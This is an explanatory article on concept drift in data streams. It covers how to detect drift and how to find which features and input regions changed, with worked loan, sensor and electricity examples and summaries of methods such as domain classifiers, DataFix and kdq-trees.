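# Explaining and localizing concept drift: which features and input regions changed

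## What is concept drift, and what does an alarm leave out?

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that produces a system's data. For example, a bank trains a model on one year's loan applications, and the next year different people apply, or the same kinds of people repay less reliably. Or a camera above a production line ages and its pictures darken. A model in use then receives data that differs from its training data, and its predictions can get worse even though the model hasn't changed.

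Statisticians have designed alarms for such changes since the 1950s, and dozens now exist. A smaller group of researchers studies how to find out, after an alarm, which measurements changed, for which cases, and how. Developers of language models face a similar problem when they update a model and need to know which of its behaviours the update changed.

### Data streams and the kinds of drift

The usual setting is a data stream, which *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines as an endless sequence of pairs (X, Y), an input and an outcome. For the bank, X is everything on the application form, and Y records whether the borrower defaulted (failed to repay). The pair that arrives at time t is drawn from a probability distribution Pₜ(X, Y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome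 at that time. Drift has occurred if this distribution differs between two times. The bank can observe only the cases drawn from the distribution, and two batches of cases differ a little by chance even when the distribution has not changed.

Drift methods suit only some data that arrive over time. *One or two things we know about concept drift*, a two-part survey by Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), contrasts a stream of ballots with the temperature of an object. Drift methods suit data like the ballots, which are more or less independent of one another and are of interest for their overall distribution. The temperature is a time series, with only one value per moment, and each reading depends on the one before.

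Probability theory splits the distribution of a stream into two factors, and Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, sort drift by which of them moves:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) is a marginal distribution, the frequency of each input regardless of outcome. A single feature also has a marginal distribution, which for housing status is the share of renters and the share of owners among all applicants. P(Y | X) is a conditional distribution, the frequency of each outcome among cases with a given input. If more students apply for loans but students repay at the same rate as before, only P(X) has changed, and the drift is virtual. If the mix of applicants stays the same but students default more often, P(Y | X) has changed, and the drift is real. Both can happen at once. An analyst can look for virtual drift as soon as applications arrive, but real drift usually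 shows only in outcomes, which a bank may wait years to see. Some authors call virtual drift "data drift" and use "concept drift" only for real drift.

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. In abrupt drift, one distribution replaces another at once, as when a new law takes effect overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while and more and more cases come from the new one, as when a bank moves its branches to a new form one at a time. In incremental drift, a single distribution keeps shifting, as when inflation pushes up stated incomes. In recurring drift, old distributions come back. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) gives the example of public transport, which people use differently on workdays and at weekends.

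### Five questions, and where the alarm stops

Someone responsible for a drifting system wants to know whether the data changed, when, how much, where and what exactly happened. Answering "where" means identifying the cases, or the part of the input space, that the drift affects. Answering "what" means describing the change in a way that a person can act on. Knowing where the drift is does not always reveal what happened, as Part B of *One or two things we know about concept drift* (2024) illustrates. In quality control, picking out the odd items already helps a great deal when a new kind of defect turns up. But a degrading sensor distorts every case that arrives after the fault, so locating the affected cases does not tell the engineer which sensor to replace.

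An example from Lu and colleagues makes the limits of an alarm easy to see. Points lie evenly over a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 10. At first the line x₁ + x₂ = 8 separates two classes; later the line x₁ + x₂ = 9 does. The strip between the two lines covers 8.5% of the square, and the points in it have changed class. A model that used to be perfect now gets 8.5% of cases wrong. A detector that watches the error rate will raise an alarm, somewhat late, because it needs a minimum number of new cases, and the size of the jump gives a rough idea of severity. So the engineer learns whether, roughly when and perhaps how much. But the error rate would have jumped just as far if 8.5% of the labels all over the square had become wrong at random, or if a compact patch in one corner had switched class. Those three faults call for different repairs, and the alarm is the same for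 all of them. (Error rates are a loose guide to drift in any case, since a distribution can change without any effect on a model's errors.)

Research on drift detectors has mostly focused on whether and when drift occurs. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 widely used detectors on seven real datasets, scoring them on how many alarms were correct, how many drifts they caught, how long detection took and how often they raised false alarms. None of these scores measures whether a detector found where the change occurred. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that few detectors go beyond "when", and their experiments cast some doubt on the value of knowing only that. On 11 data streams, ordinary learning methods without any detector often predicted better than models that adapt to drift. If an alarm serves only to trigger retraining, retraining on a schedule may work as well. These results suggest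 that understanding the drift is a better reason to study it than deciding when to retrain.

### Drift as dependence between data and time

*A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2019) redefined drift in a way that made the later questions easier to answer. It treats the time at which each case arrives as a random variable, T, alongside the data X (or X and Y together, if outcomes matter). The process drifts exactly when X and T are statistically dependent, meaning that knowing one changes the odds for the other. This definition also fixes a problem with older ones, under which two people who sampled the same source at different rates could end up with one sample that had drift and one that had none. *Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)* (Hinder, Artelt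 and Hammer, 2020) presented a detector based on this equivalence between drift and dependence.

Two windows are enough to see why it holds. A window is a stretch of time whose data the analyst pools. Suppose the earlier and the later window hold equally many cases, and one kind of case, x, makes up 3% of the earlier window and 6% of the later. Shuffle all the records together and draw one. Before anyone reads it, the chance that it comes from the later window is one half. If it turns out to be of kind x, Bayes' rule gives a different chance:

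P(T = later | X = x) = P(X = x | T = later) × P(T = later) / P(X = x) = 0.06 × 0.5 / 0.045 = 2/3

If x had been equally common in both windows, the chance would have stayed at one half. "No drift" therefore means that P(T | X = x) = P(T) for every x. This makes X and T independent, which can also be written P(X, T) = P(X) × P(T). Drift means that the equality fails for some x, and drift localization is the search for the cases where it fails. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2026) defines localization by comparing P(T | X = x) with P(T). Similarly, real drift means that Y and T are dependent given X, so among cases with the same input, knowing the outcome helps to guess the window.

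The vague question of what changed can be recast as an ordinary prediction problem by asking what predicts which window a sample came from. Machine learning has many tools for such problems, including some that explain how a model arrives at its predictions.

The choice of windows can make a comparison misleading, though. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer describe a process whose average rises and falls like a sine wave. If both windows span a whole number of cycles, the pooled data have the same distribution in each, and a comparison finds no difference even though the average keeps changing. Gower-Winter and colleagues use a distribution whose average climbs in steps from 0 to 10. If the record is split in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by about 5, half the difference between the start and the end. They conclude that drift detection is "ill-posed", because an alarm depends on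 the windows as much as on the process, and real data seldom offer a way to check it. This criticism seems right for claims that the process changed at some moment. It applies less to the narrower question of how the data in one chosen window differ from the data in another, which has a definite answer once the windows are fixed. Most methods that locate drift address this narrower question, so their findings hold only for the pair of windows compared.

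### The domain classifier

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell which window a case came from. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, trace the idea to a 2003 paper by Friedman. They label every case from the earlier window 0 and every case from the later window 1, shuffle the cases, and set a part aside. They then train a classifier on the rest to predict the label, and compare its accuracy on the part set aside with the accuracy expected by chance. If the windows are the same size and there is no drift, the classifier has nothing to learn and gets about half the cases right.

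If a classifier trained to tell the windows apart does better than chance, the analyst can inspect it to learn about the drift. Its predicted probabilities show which cases look most typical of one window, which helps locate where the data changed. The features it relies on most help identify what changed. Its accuracy, the share of cases it assigns to the correct window, measures how much the data changed.

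However, *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron, 2016) reports simulations in which tests based on accuracy missed real differences more often than purpose-built statistical tests did. In the example above, if x doubles from 3% to 6% and everything else shrinks in proportion, the best possible classifier is right 51.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. An accuracy near chance is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

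### Telling drift from luck

Suppose a domain classifier gets 220 of 400 held-out cases right, or 55%. Random guessing would get at least that many right about 2.6% of the time. This figure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no drift. It is not the probability that there is no drift. By convention, many researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

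Most measures of difference can't be modeled as simple coin tosses, so analysts use a permutation test instead. They randomly shuffle the window labels among the cases, which breaks any link between data and time, and compute the measure again. Repeating this a thousand times gives a thousand values produced by chance alone. If 12 of them are at least as large as the value from the real labels, the p-value is about 1.2%.

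A small p-value is a poor guide to the size of a change. Industry often measures size with the Population Stability Index, which multiplies the difference between each category's shares in the two windows by the logarithm of their ratio, then sums the results. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.10 means little change and a value of 0.25 or more calls for action. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that these limits have no statistical basis, because the values that arise by chance depend on the number of categories and cases. With five categories and 500 cases per window, any value above about 0.04 is significant at the 5% level under Ba's recommended formula. With 50 cases per window, the threshold is about 0.38, so an index of 0.30 would call for action under the rule of thumb even though chance could easily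 explain it.

Locating a change usually takes many tests, one for each feature or region, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* puts the chance of at least one in ten independent tests at 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests a p-value must be below 0.5%. This is safe but discards many true findings. An analyst who can accept a few mistakes may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Ba uses to monitor many features at once, does this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest and giving each its own limit. With ten tests, the limit is 0.5% for the smallest, 1% for the next, 1.5%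 for the third and so on. The procedure reports every finding up to the last one that meets its limit. If three p-values are 0.1%, 0.8% and 1.2% and the other seven are large, Bonferroni reports one finding and Benjamini-Hochberg reports three.

Even with the right corrections, a test of one small region is weaker than a test of all the data. Most methods that locate drift test groups of similar cases one at a time. Hinder and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that each test then has few cases and easily misses a real change. In one stream of photographs, the only drift was that fish faced left in one window and right in the other. The team used 250 images per window for this stream, compared with 60 for easier streams, because no method did better than chance with fewer.

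When researchers know which cases drift affected, usually because they introduced the drift themselves, they can evaluate a method that gives every case a score. A common measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen affected case scores higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one. For example, two affected and three unaffected cases form six pairs. If the affected case scores higher in five of them, the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC measures only the ranking, so a method can have a high ROC-AUC without providing a score threshold that separates affected from unaffected cases.

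### A lender with two windows

A hypothetical lender records two features of each applicant, employment and housing, and later records whether the borrower defaulted. Each window holds 1,200 applicants.

| Group | Applicants, earlier window | Applicants, later window | Default rate, earlier window | Default rate, later window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed renters | 250 | 350 | 10% | 20% |
| Employed owners | 250 | 150 | 10% | 10% |
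| Self-employed renters | 250 | 150 | 10% | 10% |
| Self-employed owners | 250 | 350 | 10% | 10% |
| Retired renters | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Retired owners | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10% |

The lender's analyst has the applicant counts at once and the default rates only after the loans have run their course.

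## Which features changed?

The simplest way to find out which features changed is to test them one at a time. For a numerical feature such as income, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The analyst compares the share of cases below each threshold in the earlier and later windows, and the largest gap is the test statistic. If 30% of earlier applicants and 42% of later ones earn less than 20,000, and no other threshold gives a wider gap, the statistic is 0.12. With 1,200 cases per window, a statistic above about 0.055 is significant at the 5% level. Categories such as renter and owner have no natural order, so the analyst compares their counts with a chi-squared test.

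Testing many features requires a correction for multiple testing, usually Bonferroni's. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes the standard method, which raises an alarm if any feature's p-value is below the corrected threshold. The features with p-values below the threshold are also the ones reported as changed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton tried this method on image data in *Failing Loudly* (2018), and later researchers often use it as a baseline.

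On the lender's data, the recipe finds nothing.

| | Earlier window | Later window |
|---|---|---|
| Employed / self-employed / retired | 500 / 500 / 200 | 500 / 500 / 200 |
| Renters / owners | 600 / 600 | 600 / 600 |
| Renters among the employed | 50% | 70% |
| Renters among the self-employed | 50% | 30% |
| Renters among the retired | 50% | 50% |

The relationship between the two features changed, but each feature's marginal distribution is exactly the same in both windows, so no test of a single feature can detect the change, however many applicants there are. The share of renters among the employed rose from 50% to 70%. With 500 employed applicants in each window, a gap that wide would arise by chance about once in ten billion comparisons.

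Tests of single features can also miss changes in the link between inputs and outcomes. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) used streams designed so that P(Y | X) changed while P(X) stayed fixed. Tests of single categorical features, including the Population Stability Index, detected none of the changes in four of the five families of streams. Several tests that compare all columns jointly detected every change in all five families, but a joint test gives one result for all the columns together, so it doesn't show which columns are involved.

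### Measuring every combination

An early answer was to measure drift in combinations of features as well as in single ones. Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, pointed out that where data drift all the time, an alarm should always be on and is therefore of little use. They proposed "concept drift maps", which show how much each feature, and each combination of features, has drifted. Their measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between the two windows' shares:

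σ(Z) = ½ × Σ |P_earlier(z) − P_later(z)|

Z is any set of features, and the sum runs over all its possible values z. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Webb and colleagues cut numerical features into five bins first. A map of the loan data has three entries: 0 for employment, 0 for housing and 0.17 for the pair. The pair's distance is 0.17 because four of the six groups each differ by 100 applicants out of 1,200.

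One of their examples is electricity trading in Australia, where they compared the 30 days before each date with the 30 days after it. Drift jumped on 2 May 1997, and the map showed that the jump came from three of the five features: price and demand in Victoria, and the power transferred between Victoria and New South Wales. All three had been constant until that date, when a trial market between the states opened. The other two features, price and demand in New South Wales, drifted about as much as before. In flight data, the features that changed most depended on the length of the windows. The time of day and the flight number changed most from one day to the next, while the airports and the length of the flights changed most from one week to the next.

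Webb and colleagues also showed why a single score for all the features together is not enough. Adding a feature can never lower the total variation distance, so small differences accumulate. If each of 1,000 independent yes/no features moves from 50% to 55% yes, each feature's distance is 0.05, but their joint distance is about 0.89. A map avoids this by keeping the combinations separate, but there may be a great many, since 376 features form 70,500 pairs, before any triples.

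### Testing each feature given the others

Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Feature Shift Detection*, need only one test per feature. Their main case is a sensor network in which an intruder has taken over a sensor and replays its readings from the day before. The replayed readings have the usual marginal distribution, so a test of that sensor alone does not detect the attack, but they no longer rise and fall with the readings of nearby sensors.

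The test therefore compares conditional distributions. Let xⱼ be the value of feature j and x₋ⱼ the values of all the other features, and let p and q be the distributions in the earlier and the later window. The hypotheses for feature j are:

No shift: q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) = p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) for every x₋ⱼ

Shift: q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) ≠ p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) for at least one x₋ⱼ

The test statistic is the expected conditional distance:

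γⱼ = E[φ(p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ), q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ))]

Here φ is a measure of distance between two distributions, and E is the average over the values of the other features. For housing in the loan table, with total variation as φ, the distance is 0.20 in both the employed and self-employed groups and 0 in the retired group. The average weighted by group size is 0.17.

To find out how large γⱼ can get by chance, Kulinski and colleagues pool the two windows, repeatedly draw random pairs of windows from the pool, and compute γⱼ for each pair. If any feature's γⱼ exceeds its Bonferroni-corrected limit, they conclude that something shifted and name the feature with the largest γⱼ.

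The hard part is estimating the conditional distributions, because few cases share the same values of all the other features. One option is to use the cases with the most similar values, but with many features even the nearest cases can be far apart. The alternative is to fit a density model to each window, a formula or neural network that gives the probability density p(x) of any combination of readings. Computing every conditional distribution from such a model is slow, so Kulinski and colleagues compare slopes instead. The logarithm of the density splits into two terms:

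log p(x) = log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) + log p(x₋ⱼ)

The last term does not contain xⱼ, so the log joint density and the log conditional density have the same slope with respect to xⱼ. The slopes for all features make up the gradient of log p(x), which statisticians call the score. Neural network software computes the whole gradient in one forward pass, which evaluates log p(x), and one backward pass, which computes the slopes. The statistic for feature j is the average squared difference between its slopes under the earlier and later models. This shortcut needs numerical features, so it would not work on employment and housing as the lender records them.

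The final step, choosing the largest statistic, matters because significance tests alone can flag sensors that were not tampered with. Suppose three sensors have normally distributed readings, with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, and an intruder replaces the third sensor's readings with a recording. The third sensor's conditional distribution changes, but so do those of the other two, because the third no longer helps to predict them. The null hypothesis of no shift is therefore false for all three, and a long enough record would make all three tests significant. In this example, the score statistic is 3.6 times as large for the third sensor as for either of the others, so choosing the largest identifies the right one.

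Kulinski and colleagues simulated networks of 25 sensors in which the hijacked sensor kept its marginal distribution. They varied the mutual information between that sensor and the rest, which measures how much the other sensors reveal about it. At 0.2, the highest level, the score method had a precision of 0.93 (the share of sensors it flagged that were hijacked) and a recall of 0.96 (the share of attacks in which it identified the hijacked sensor). Recall fell to 0.55 at 0.05 and to 0.13 at 0.01. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests of single sensors had a recall of zero at every level because they compare only marginal distributions. The score method took 0.044 seconds per test, compared with 1.4 seconds for a version that computes the conditional distributions from the same kind of model.

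Identifying the hijacked sensors took more data than detecting the attack. In one type of network with three hijacked sensors, windows of 400 readings were enough to detect every attack, but the method identified only 52% of the hijacked sensors. With 1,000 readings, it identified 76%. Ba found the same pattern within a single feature. When two of five categories had changed, 500 cases per window were plenty to detect the change clearly, but the method identified exactly the two changed categories only 61% of the time. With 5,000 cases, it did so 98% of the time.

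Results on real data were much worse. Kulinski and colleagues used records of household energy use, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths, and scrambled some of the features to simulate attacks. When they first shuffled the records in time, so that nothing else drifted, the score method found between 45% and 96% of the scrambled features. With the records in their true order, the basic version raised an alarm every time, even when there was no attack. A version that allowed for ordinary change over time found less than 4% of the scrambled features, because natural shifts hid the attacks.

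The method also assumes that an attacker controls only some of the sensors, since otherwise there is nothing reliable to compare them with, and that the sensors do not causally influence one another. The second assumption often fails outside security, where a change in one feature tends to cause changes in others.

### Features that start a drift and features that follow

Heating a closed cylinder of gas raises both its temperature and its pressure. Both features drift, but the change in temperature explains the change in pressure. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Jakob and Hammer, 2020) uses this example to distinguish drift-inducing features from faithfully drifting ones. A set of features is drift-inducing if, given their values, the distribution of the remaining features is the same at all times. The whole set of features always qualifies, so the interesting sets are the minimal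 ones, which stop qualifying if any feature is removed. A feature in a minimal set is a drift-inducing feature. A feature that drifts but belongs to no minimal set is faithfully drifting, because it changes only through its fixed relationship to other features.

A third feature shows how this differs from testing features one by one. Suppose the cylinder has a heater with a dial. At first the temperature is about 20 degrees plus 10 for each step on the dial. After the heater develops a fault, the temperature is about 30 degrees plus 10 for each step. People use the dial the same way as before, and the pressure still follows from the temperature, with some random variation.

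| Feature | Its own distribution | Its distribution given the other two | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial | Same | Changed | Drift-inducing |
| Temperature | Changed | Changed | Drift-inducing |
| Pressure | Changed | Same | Faithfully drifting |

Tests of single features would report that temperature and pressure changed, but the minimal drift-inducing set is the dial and temperature. Although people use the dial as they did before, a reading of 70 degrees used to mean that the dial was at 5 and now means that it is at 4. Temperature alone therefore doesn't account for all of the drift, so the set includes the dial.

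*On the Fine Structure of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) restates the definitions in terms of mutual information and explains that, as a result, the drift-inducing features are those that the drift affects directly, together with their direct causes. This is why the set can include other features even though the fault affected only the temperature. The paper leaves aside a full causal analysis, while *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) uses causal discovery to look for the features that time affects directly. An engineer can best treat a drift-inducing set as a shortlist, because it leaves out features that changed only in response to others, but some of the features it contains may be working as before.

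The minimal set is not always unique. If the log records the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, either column can replace the other, so there are two equally good explanations. Hinder, Jakob and Hammer proved that the minimal set is unique if every combination of values has some chance of occurring. That condition fails when one column duplicates another.

The domain classifier from the previous section is a practical way to find these features. *Feature Selection for Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder and Hammer, 2023) proved that a feature drifts exactly when it is relevant to predicting time, alone or together with other features. If every combination of values can occur, the drift-inducing features are those that improve the prediction even when all the others are available. Any standard feature selection method can therefore search for them.

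The 2024 paper tested four methods for finding drift-inducing features on simulated networks of 35 features with 500 cases each. Boruta, which checks whether a feature is more useful to a classifier than shuffled copies of the features are, was usually the best. Its median ROC-AUC was 0.99 when the drift affected one feature and the features had few links between them, but only 0.60 when it affected five features in a densely linked network. Scoring each feature separately was little better than guessing, with medians between 0.50 and 0.55.

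### Why the loan data do not single out a feature

The lender's analyst now knows that the relationship between employment and housing has changed, and wants to know which of the two is responsible. The expected conditional distance can't settle this, because it is 0.17 both for housing given employment and for employment given housing. The second figure is also 0.17 because the employed rise from 42% to 58% of renters and the self-employed fall from 42% to 25%, with the reverse among owners.

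Data on more applicants would not show which feature changed. Suppose the applicants stayed the same, but in the later window clerks recorded 100 employed owners as renters and 100 self-employed renters as owners. This would produce exactly the later column of the loan table. The same column would result if clerks had instead recorded 100 self-employed renters as employed and 100 employed owners as self-employed. It could also arise without any recording errors, if employed renters and self-employed owners became keener to borrow while employed owners and self-employed renters lost interest. The numbers are identical in all three cases, so no method can distinguish them using the table alone.

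*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem of telling corrupted features from clean ones. Suppose the two groups are the same size, each looks normal on its own, and only the relationship between them has broken. The data then can't reveal which group is corrupted. The paper therefore assumes that most features are clean, which can't be true when one of only two features is corrupted.

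A third column might help. If the application form also includes monthly rent, and 100 of the employed "renters" in the later window pay none, the housing column is probably wrong. The analyst could also ask whether anyone changed the form.

### Removing features until the windows look alike

Barrabés and colleagues define the shifted features as the smallest set whose removal leaves the two windows with the same distribution. Their method, DataFix, searches for that set with a domain classifier:

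1. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to tell the two windows apart.
2. It estimates the total variation distance from the forest's accuracy on held-out cases. For windows of equal size, this is twice the accuracy minus one.
3. It ranks the features by how much the trees rely on them and removes those at the top, usually more of them if the distance is large.
4. It trains a new forest on the remaining features and repeats the process until the distance is at most 0.02, half of the features are gone or no feature stands out.
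5. It looks back over the rounds for the point after which further removals barely reduced the distance, and it reports only the features removed up to then.

Retraining is useful because similar features can mask each other's importance. If two columns carry the same information, the forest may use mostly one of them, and the other will look unimportant until the first is removed.

On the loan data, the best possible classifier is right 58.3% of the time, which gives a distance of 0.17. Removing either feature brings the distance to zero, so DataFix would select whichever happened to rank higher in the sample. Under the definition of Hinder, Jakob and Hammer, both features are drift-inducing. The two definitions also give different answers for the heater. Temperature and pressure are the shifted features under the definition of Barrabés and colleagues, because removing them leaves only the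 dial, which has not changed. Under the definition of Hinder, Jakob and Hammer, the drift-inducing features are the dial and temperature. To make two datasets comparable, it makes sense to drop or repair temperature and pressure, but an engineer looking for the fault should start with the dial and temperature.

Barrabés and colleagues tested DataFix on 12 datasets with between 8 and 198,473 features. They split each dataset at random into two halves and altered 5%, 10% or 25% of the features in one half, for example by adding noise, reversing the values or shuffling them among the cases. They scored each method by F-1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. DataFix did better overall than eight other methods. Four of these were versions of the conditional tests by Kulinski and colleagues, which did worse than DataFix even when given the number of features to find.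 Methods that score features one at a time worked well when the marginal distributions changed but failed completely when only the correlations changed.

DataFix is slow on large datasets because it trains new forests for every comparison. In *Feature Shift Localization Network*, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network in advance on 1,350 datasets, altering some features each time so that they knew which ones had shifted. The network summarizes each window with ordinary statistics, such as means and histograms, and with learned summaries, some of which capture relationships between features. It uses the squared differences between the two windows' summaries to estimate the probability that each feature has shifted, and reports those above 50%. It can process a new pair of windows in a single pass without further training.

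The network had a mean F-1 of 0.894 on the 12 datasets and types of alteration it had not seen in training. DataFix was about as accurate, but the network was 36 times as fast on average. The researchers also compared both methods on two image collections, where the features are pixel values.

| | DataFix | Feature Shift Localization Network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean F-1, CIFAR10 images | 0.891 | 0.957 |
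| Mean F-1, COIL-100 images | 0.981 | 0.972 |
| Mean running time, CIFAR10 images | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Mean running time, COIL-100 images | 2 hours 55 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Running time, human traits (1,227 features) | up to 13 hours | 2 minutes |
| Running time, dog DNA (198,473 features) | up to 9 hours | 12 minutes |

These times leave out the network's seven days of training, which users of the published version don't have to repeat. DataFix remained better at detecting faint noise and numerical values replaced with plausible predictions. The network was more accurate on the datasets with the most features. For a table with a few dozen columns, speed hardly matters and either method is suitable.

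The experiments show only that both methods can find damaged columns in otherwise stable data. The researchers split each dataset at random, so the features they left alone had the same distribution in both halves. Between two successive years of loan applications, most features will have changed at least a little. The tests by Kulinski and colleagues did well on shuffled records but badly on records in their true order, and DataFix and the network may well have the same weakness. The 2025 paper acknowledges that if every feature shifted, there would be no way to tell natural differences from errors.

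### When nearly every feature is significant

With enough data, a test can detect changes that are far too small to matter. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, compared an early period of financial transactions with four later windows of 59,054 transactions each. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly, depending on the window. Yet a random forest trained to recognize fraud in the early period showed no significant loss of performance in any of the later ones. (A different kind of model, which looks for unusual transactions, did get worse, so the shifts were not harmless to every model.)

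The early period contains about 354,000 transactions. At that size, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of about 0.006 is significant at the 5% level before any correction, so a shift of 0.6 percentage points in the share of cases below some threshold is enough. Stricter corrections for multiple testing don't solve this problem, because they guard against chance findings and most of these small shifts are probably real.

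The usual remedy is to report effect sizes, which measure how far a feature moved and do not automatically grow with the number of cases. In the fraud data, the largest Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic in each window was between 0.157 and 0.225, so at least one feature had moved substantially. But the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was below 0.002. Ranking features by effect size would put the few large shifts at the top of the list instead of leaving them mixed in with 200 or more other significant features.

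An analyst still has to decide how large a shift is worth investigating, and can use past data to do so. If the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for income is typically 0.03 from one quarter to the next, a value of 0.04 is unremarkable. Kulinski and colleagues set their limits in a similar way for data in true time order, by resampling stretches of earlier data known to be clean. With these limits, they missed nearly all of the attacks.

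Another remedy is to look for a minimal set of drift-inducing features. If one faulty sensor feeds 50 calculated columns, all 51 may show large shifts, and effect sizes won't show that there is a single fault. Searching for a minimal set can often leave out the columns that shift only because another column did. Narrowing the list can also make detection more reliable. Hinder and Hammer added 250 irrelevant features to weather data and applied a test that compares all features at once. The test's ROC-AUC for telling samples with drift from samples without it fell from 0.68 to 0.52, close to guessing. When they first selected the one feature that best predicted time, the ROC-AUC was 0.91 without the irrelevant features and 0.89 with them.

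However, minimal sets are not always small. In their 2020 paper, Hinder and colleagues applied two methods to four features of the Australian electricity data. One method classified all four features as drift-inducing, and the other only three.

An effect size can also be small when a small group changes drastically. If the incomes of 1% of applicants change completely while everyone else's stay the same, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for income can't exceed 0.01. To find such a change, the analyst has to look for which cases changed as well as which features.

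## In which regions of the input space did the data change?

The loan table has only six groups, so the lender's analyst can see from the counts that employed renters and self-employed owners became more common, while employed owners and self-employed renters became rarer. Most data are not already grouped. Exact incomes, temperatures and photographs almost never repeat, so an algorithm has to decide which cases to count together before it can detect that one kind has become more common.

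An analyst may want the affected regions of the input space or just a list of the affected cases. According to *One or two things we know about concept drift*, the regions show which analyses to redo, and the list shows which old records to discard so that the others can stay in the training data.

### Why "drift at a point" needs a definition

Drift is a difference between two distributions over the whole input space, so its definition doesn't specify what drift at a single point means. If a bank records incomes to the cent, the probability that an applicant earns exactly 31,274.18 is close to zero in both windows, and comparing the two probabilities is uninformative. The usual picture of drift, a bell curve whose centre moves, doesn't help locate it either. The curve extends over the whole line, so moving it changes the density almost everywhere, and almost every point would count as affected.

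The survey localizes drift by first dividing the input space into a grid of cells and recording the share of cases in each cell at each time. Drift that moves cases from one cell to another changes these shares. Drift inside a cell does not change them and can be detected only with a finer grid. When the grid is fine enough that nothing changes inside any cell, a case's exact position reveals no more about when it arrived than its cell does.

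A region L is a drift segment if the distribution of cases within L stays the same over time, even if the share of all cases that fall in L changes. Any part of a drift segment is also a drift segment, so the interesting ones are the largest possible.

The drift locus is the part of the space that an analyst would have to remove to make the drift disappear. A region L is a drift locus if it meets two conditions:

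- the cases outside L have the same distribution among themselves at all times;
- the share of all cases that fall outside L is the same at all times.

Drift localization is the search for the minimal drift locus, which is the one contained in every other drift locus. In all practically relevant cases there is exactly one minimal drift locus, and it is empty only if there is no drift.

For the loan data, the share of each group that comes from the later window gives the answer.

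| Group | Earlier window | Later window | Share from the later window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed renters | 250 | 350 | 58% |
| Self-employed owners | 250 | 350 | 58% |
| Employed owners | 250 | 150 | 38% |
| Self-employed renters | 250 | 150 | 38% |
| Retired renters | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Retired owners | 100 | 100 | 50% |

There are three drift segments, one for each percentage. Employed renters and self-employed owners differ in both job and housing, but they belong to the same segment because both groups grew by the same factor. The minimal drift locus is all applicants except the retired. Removing the other four groups leaves 200 retired applicants in each window, half of them renters.

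The condition on shares can make the minimal drift locus cover the entire input space. This happens in the first section's example, where one kind of case doubled from 3% to 6%. The other cases kept the same distribution among themselves, but their total share fell from 97% to 94%, so they are in the locus too. This is formally correct, since one of the other cases now has a 49.2% chance of coming from the later window instead of 50%, but it doesn't help someone decide what to inspect. *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (2023) points out that a model trained to predict the window measures how strongly drift affects each place, which is more informative than knowing only whether a place is in the locus.

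According to the same paper, localization can only compare "before" with "after". Segments don't have this restriction, because the amount of data in a region can rise, fall and rise again as a unit. One way to find segments is to grow a decision tree that predicts the time of arrival, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to choose the cuts. The leaves are the segments, and the analyst doesn't have to pick a moment at which to split the data.

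### Cutting the space into boxes

Drift localization methods pool the data from two windows, group similar cases, score each group or case by how unevenly the two windows contribute to it, and test whether chance could explain the score. They differ mostly in how they form the groups.

The oldest of them comes from *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams* (Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006). Its kdq-tree cuts the space in half through the middle of the first feature's range, then cuts each half through the middle of the second feature's range, and so on, returning to the first feature after the last. It stops cutting a box when the box holds fewer than 100 cases or its sides are very short. Always cutting through the middle prevents long, thin boxes.

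Dasu and colleagues build the tree on the earlier window, count the cases from both windows in every box, and measure the overall difference with the Kullback-Leibler distance:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × log₂(P(v) / Q(v))

P(v) and Q(v) are the shares of cases that fall in box v in the two windows, after adding half a case to each box so that no share is zero. Computing the distance for 500 pairs of artificial windows drawn from a single distribution shows how large it can get by chance.

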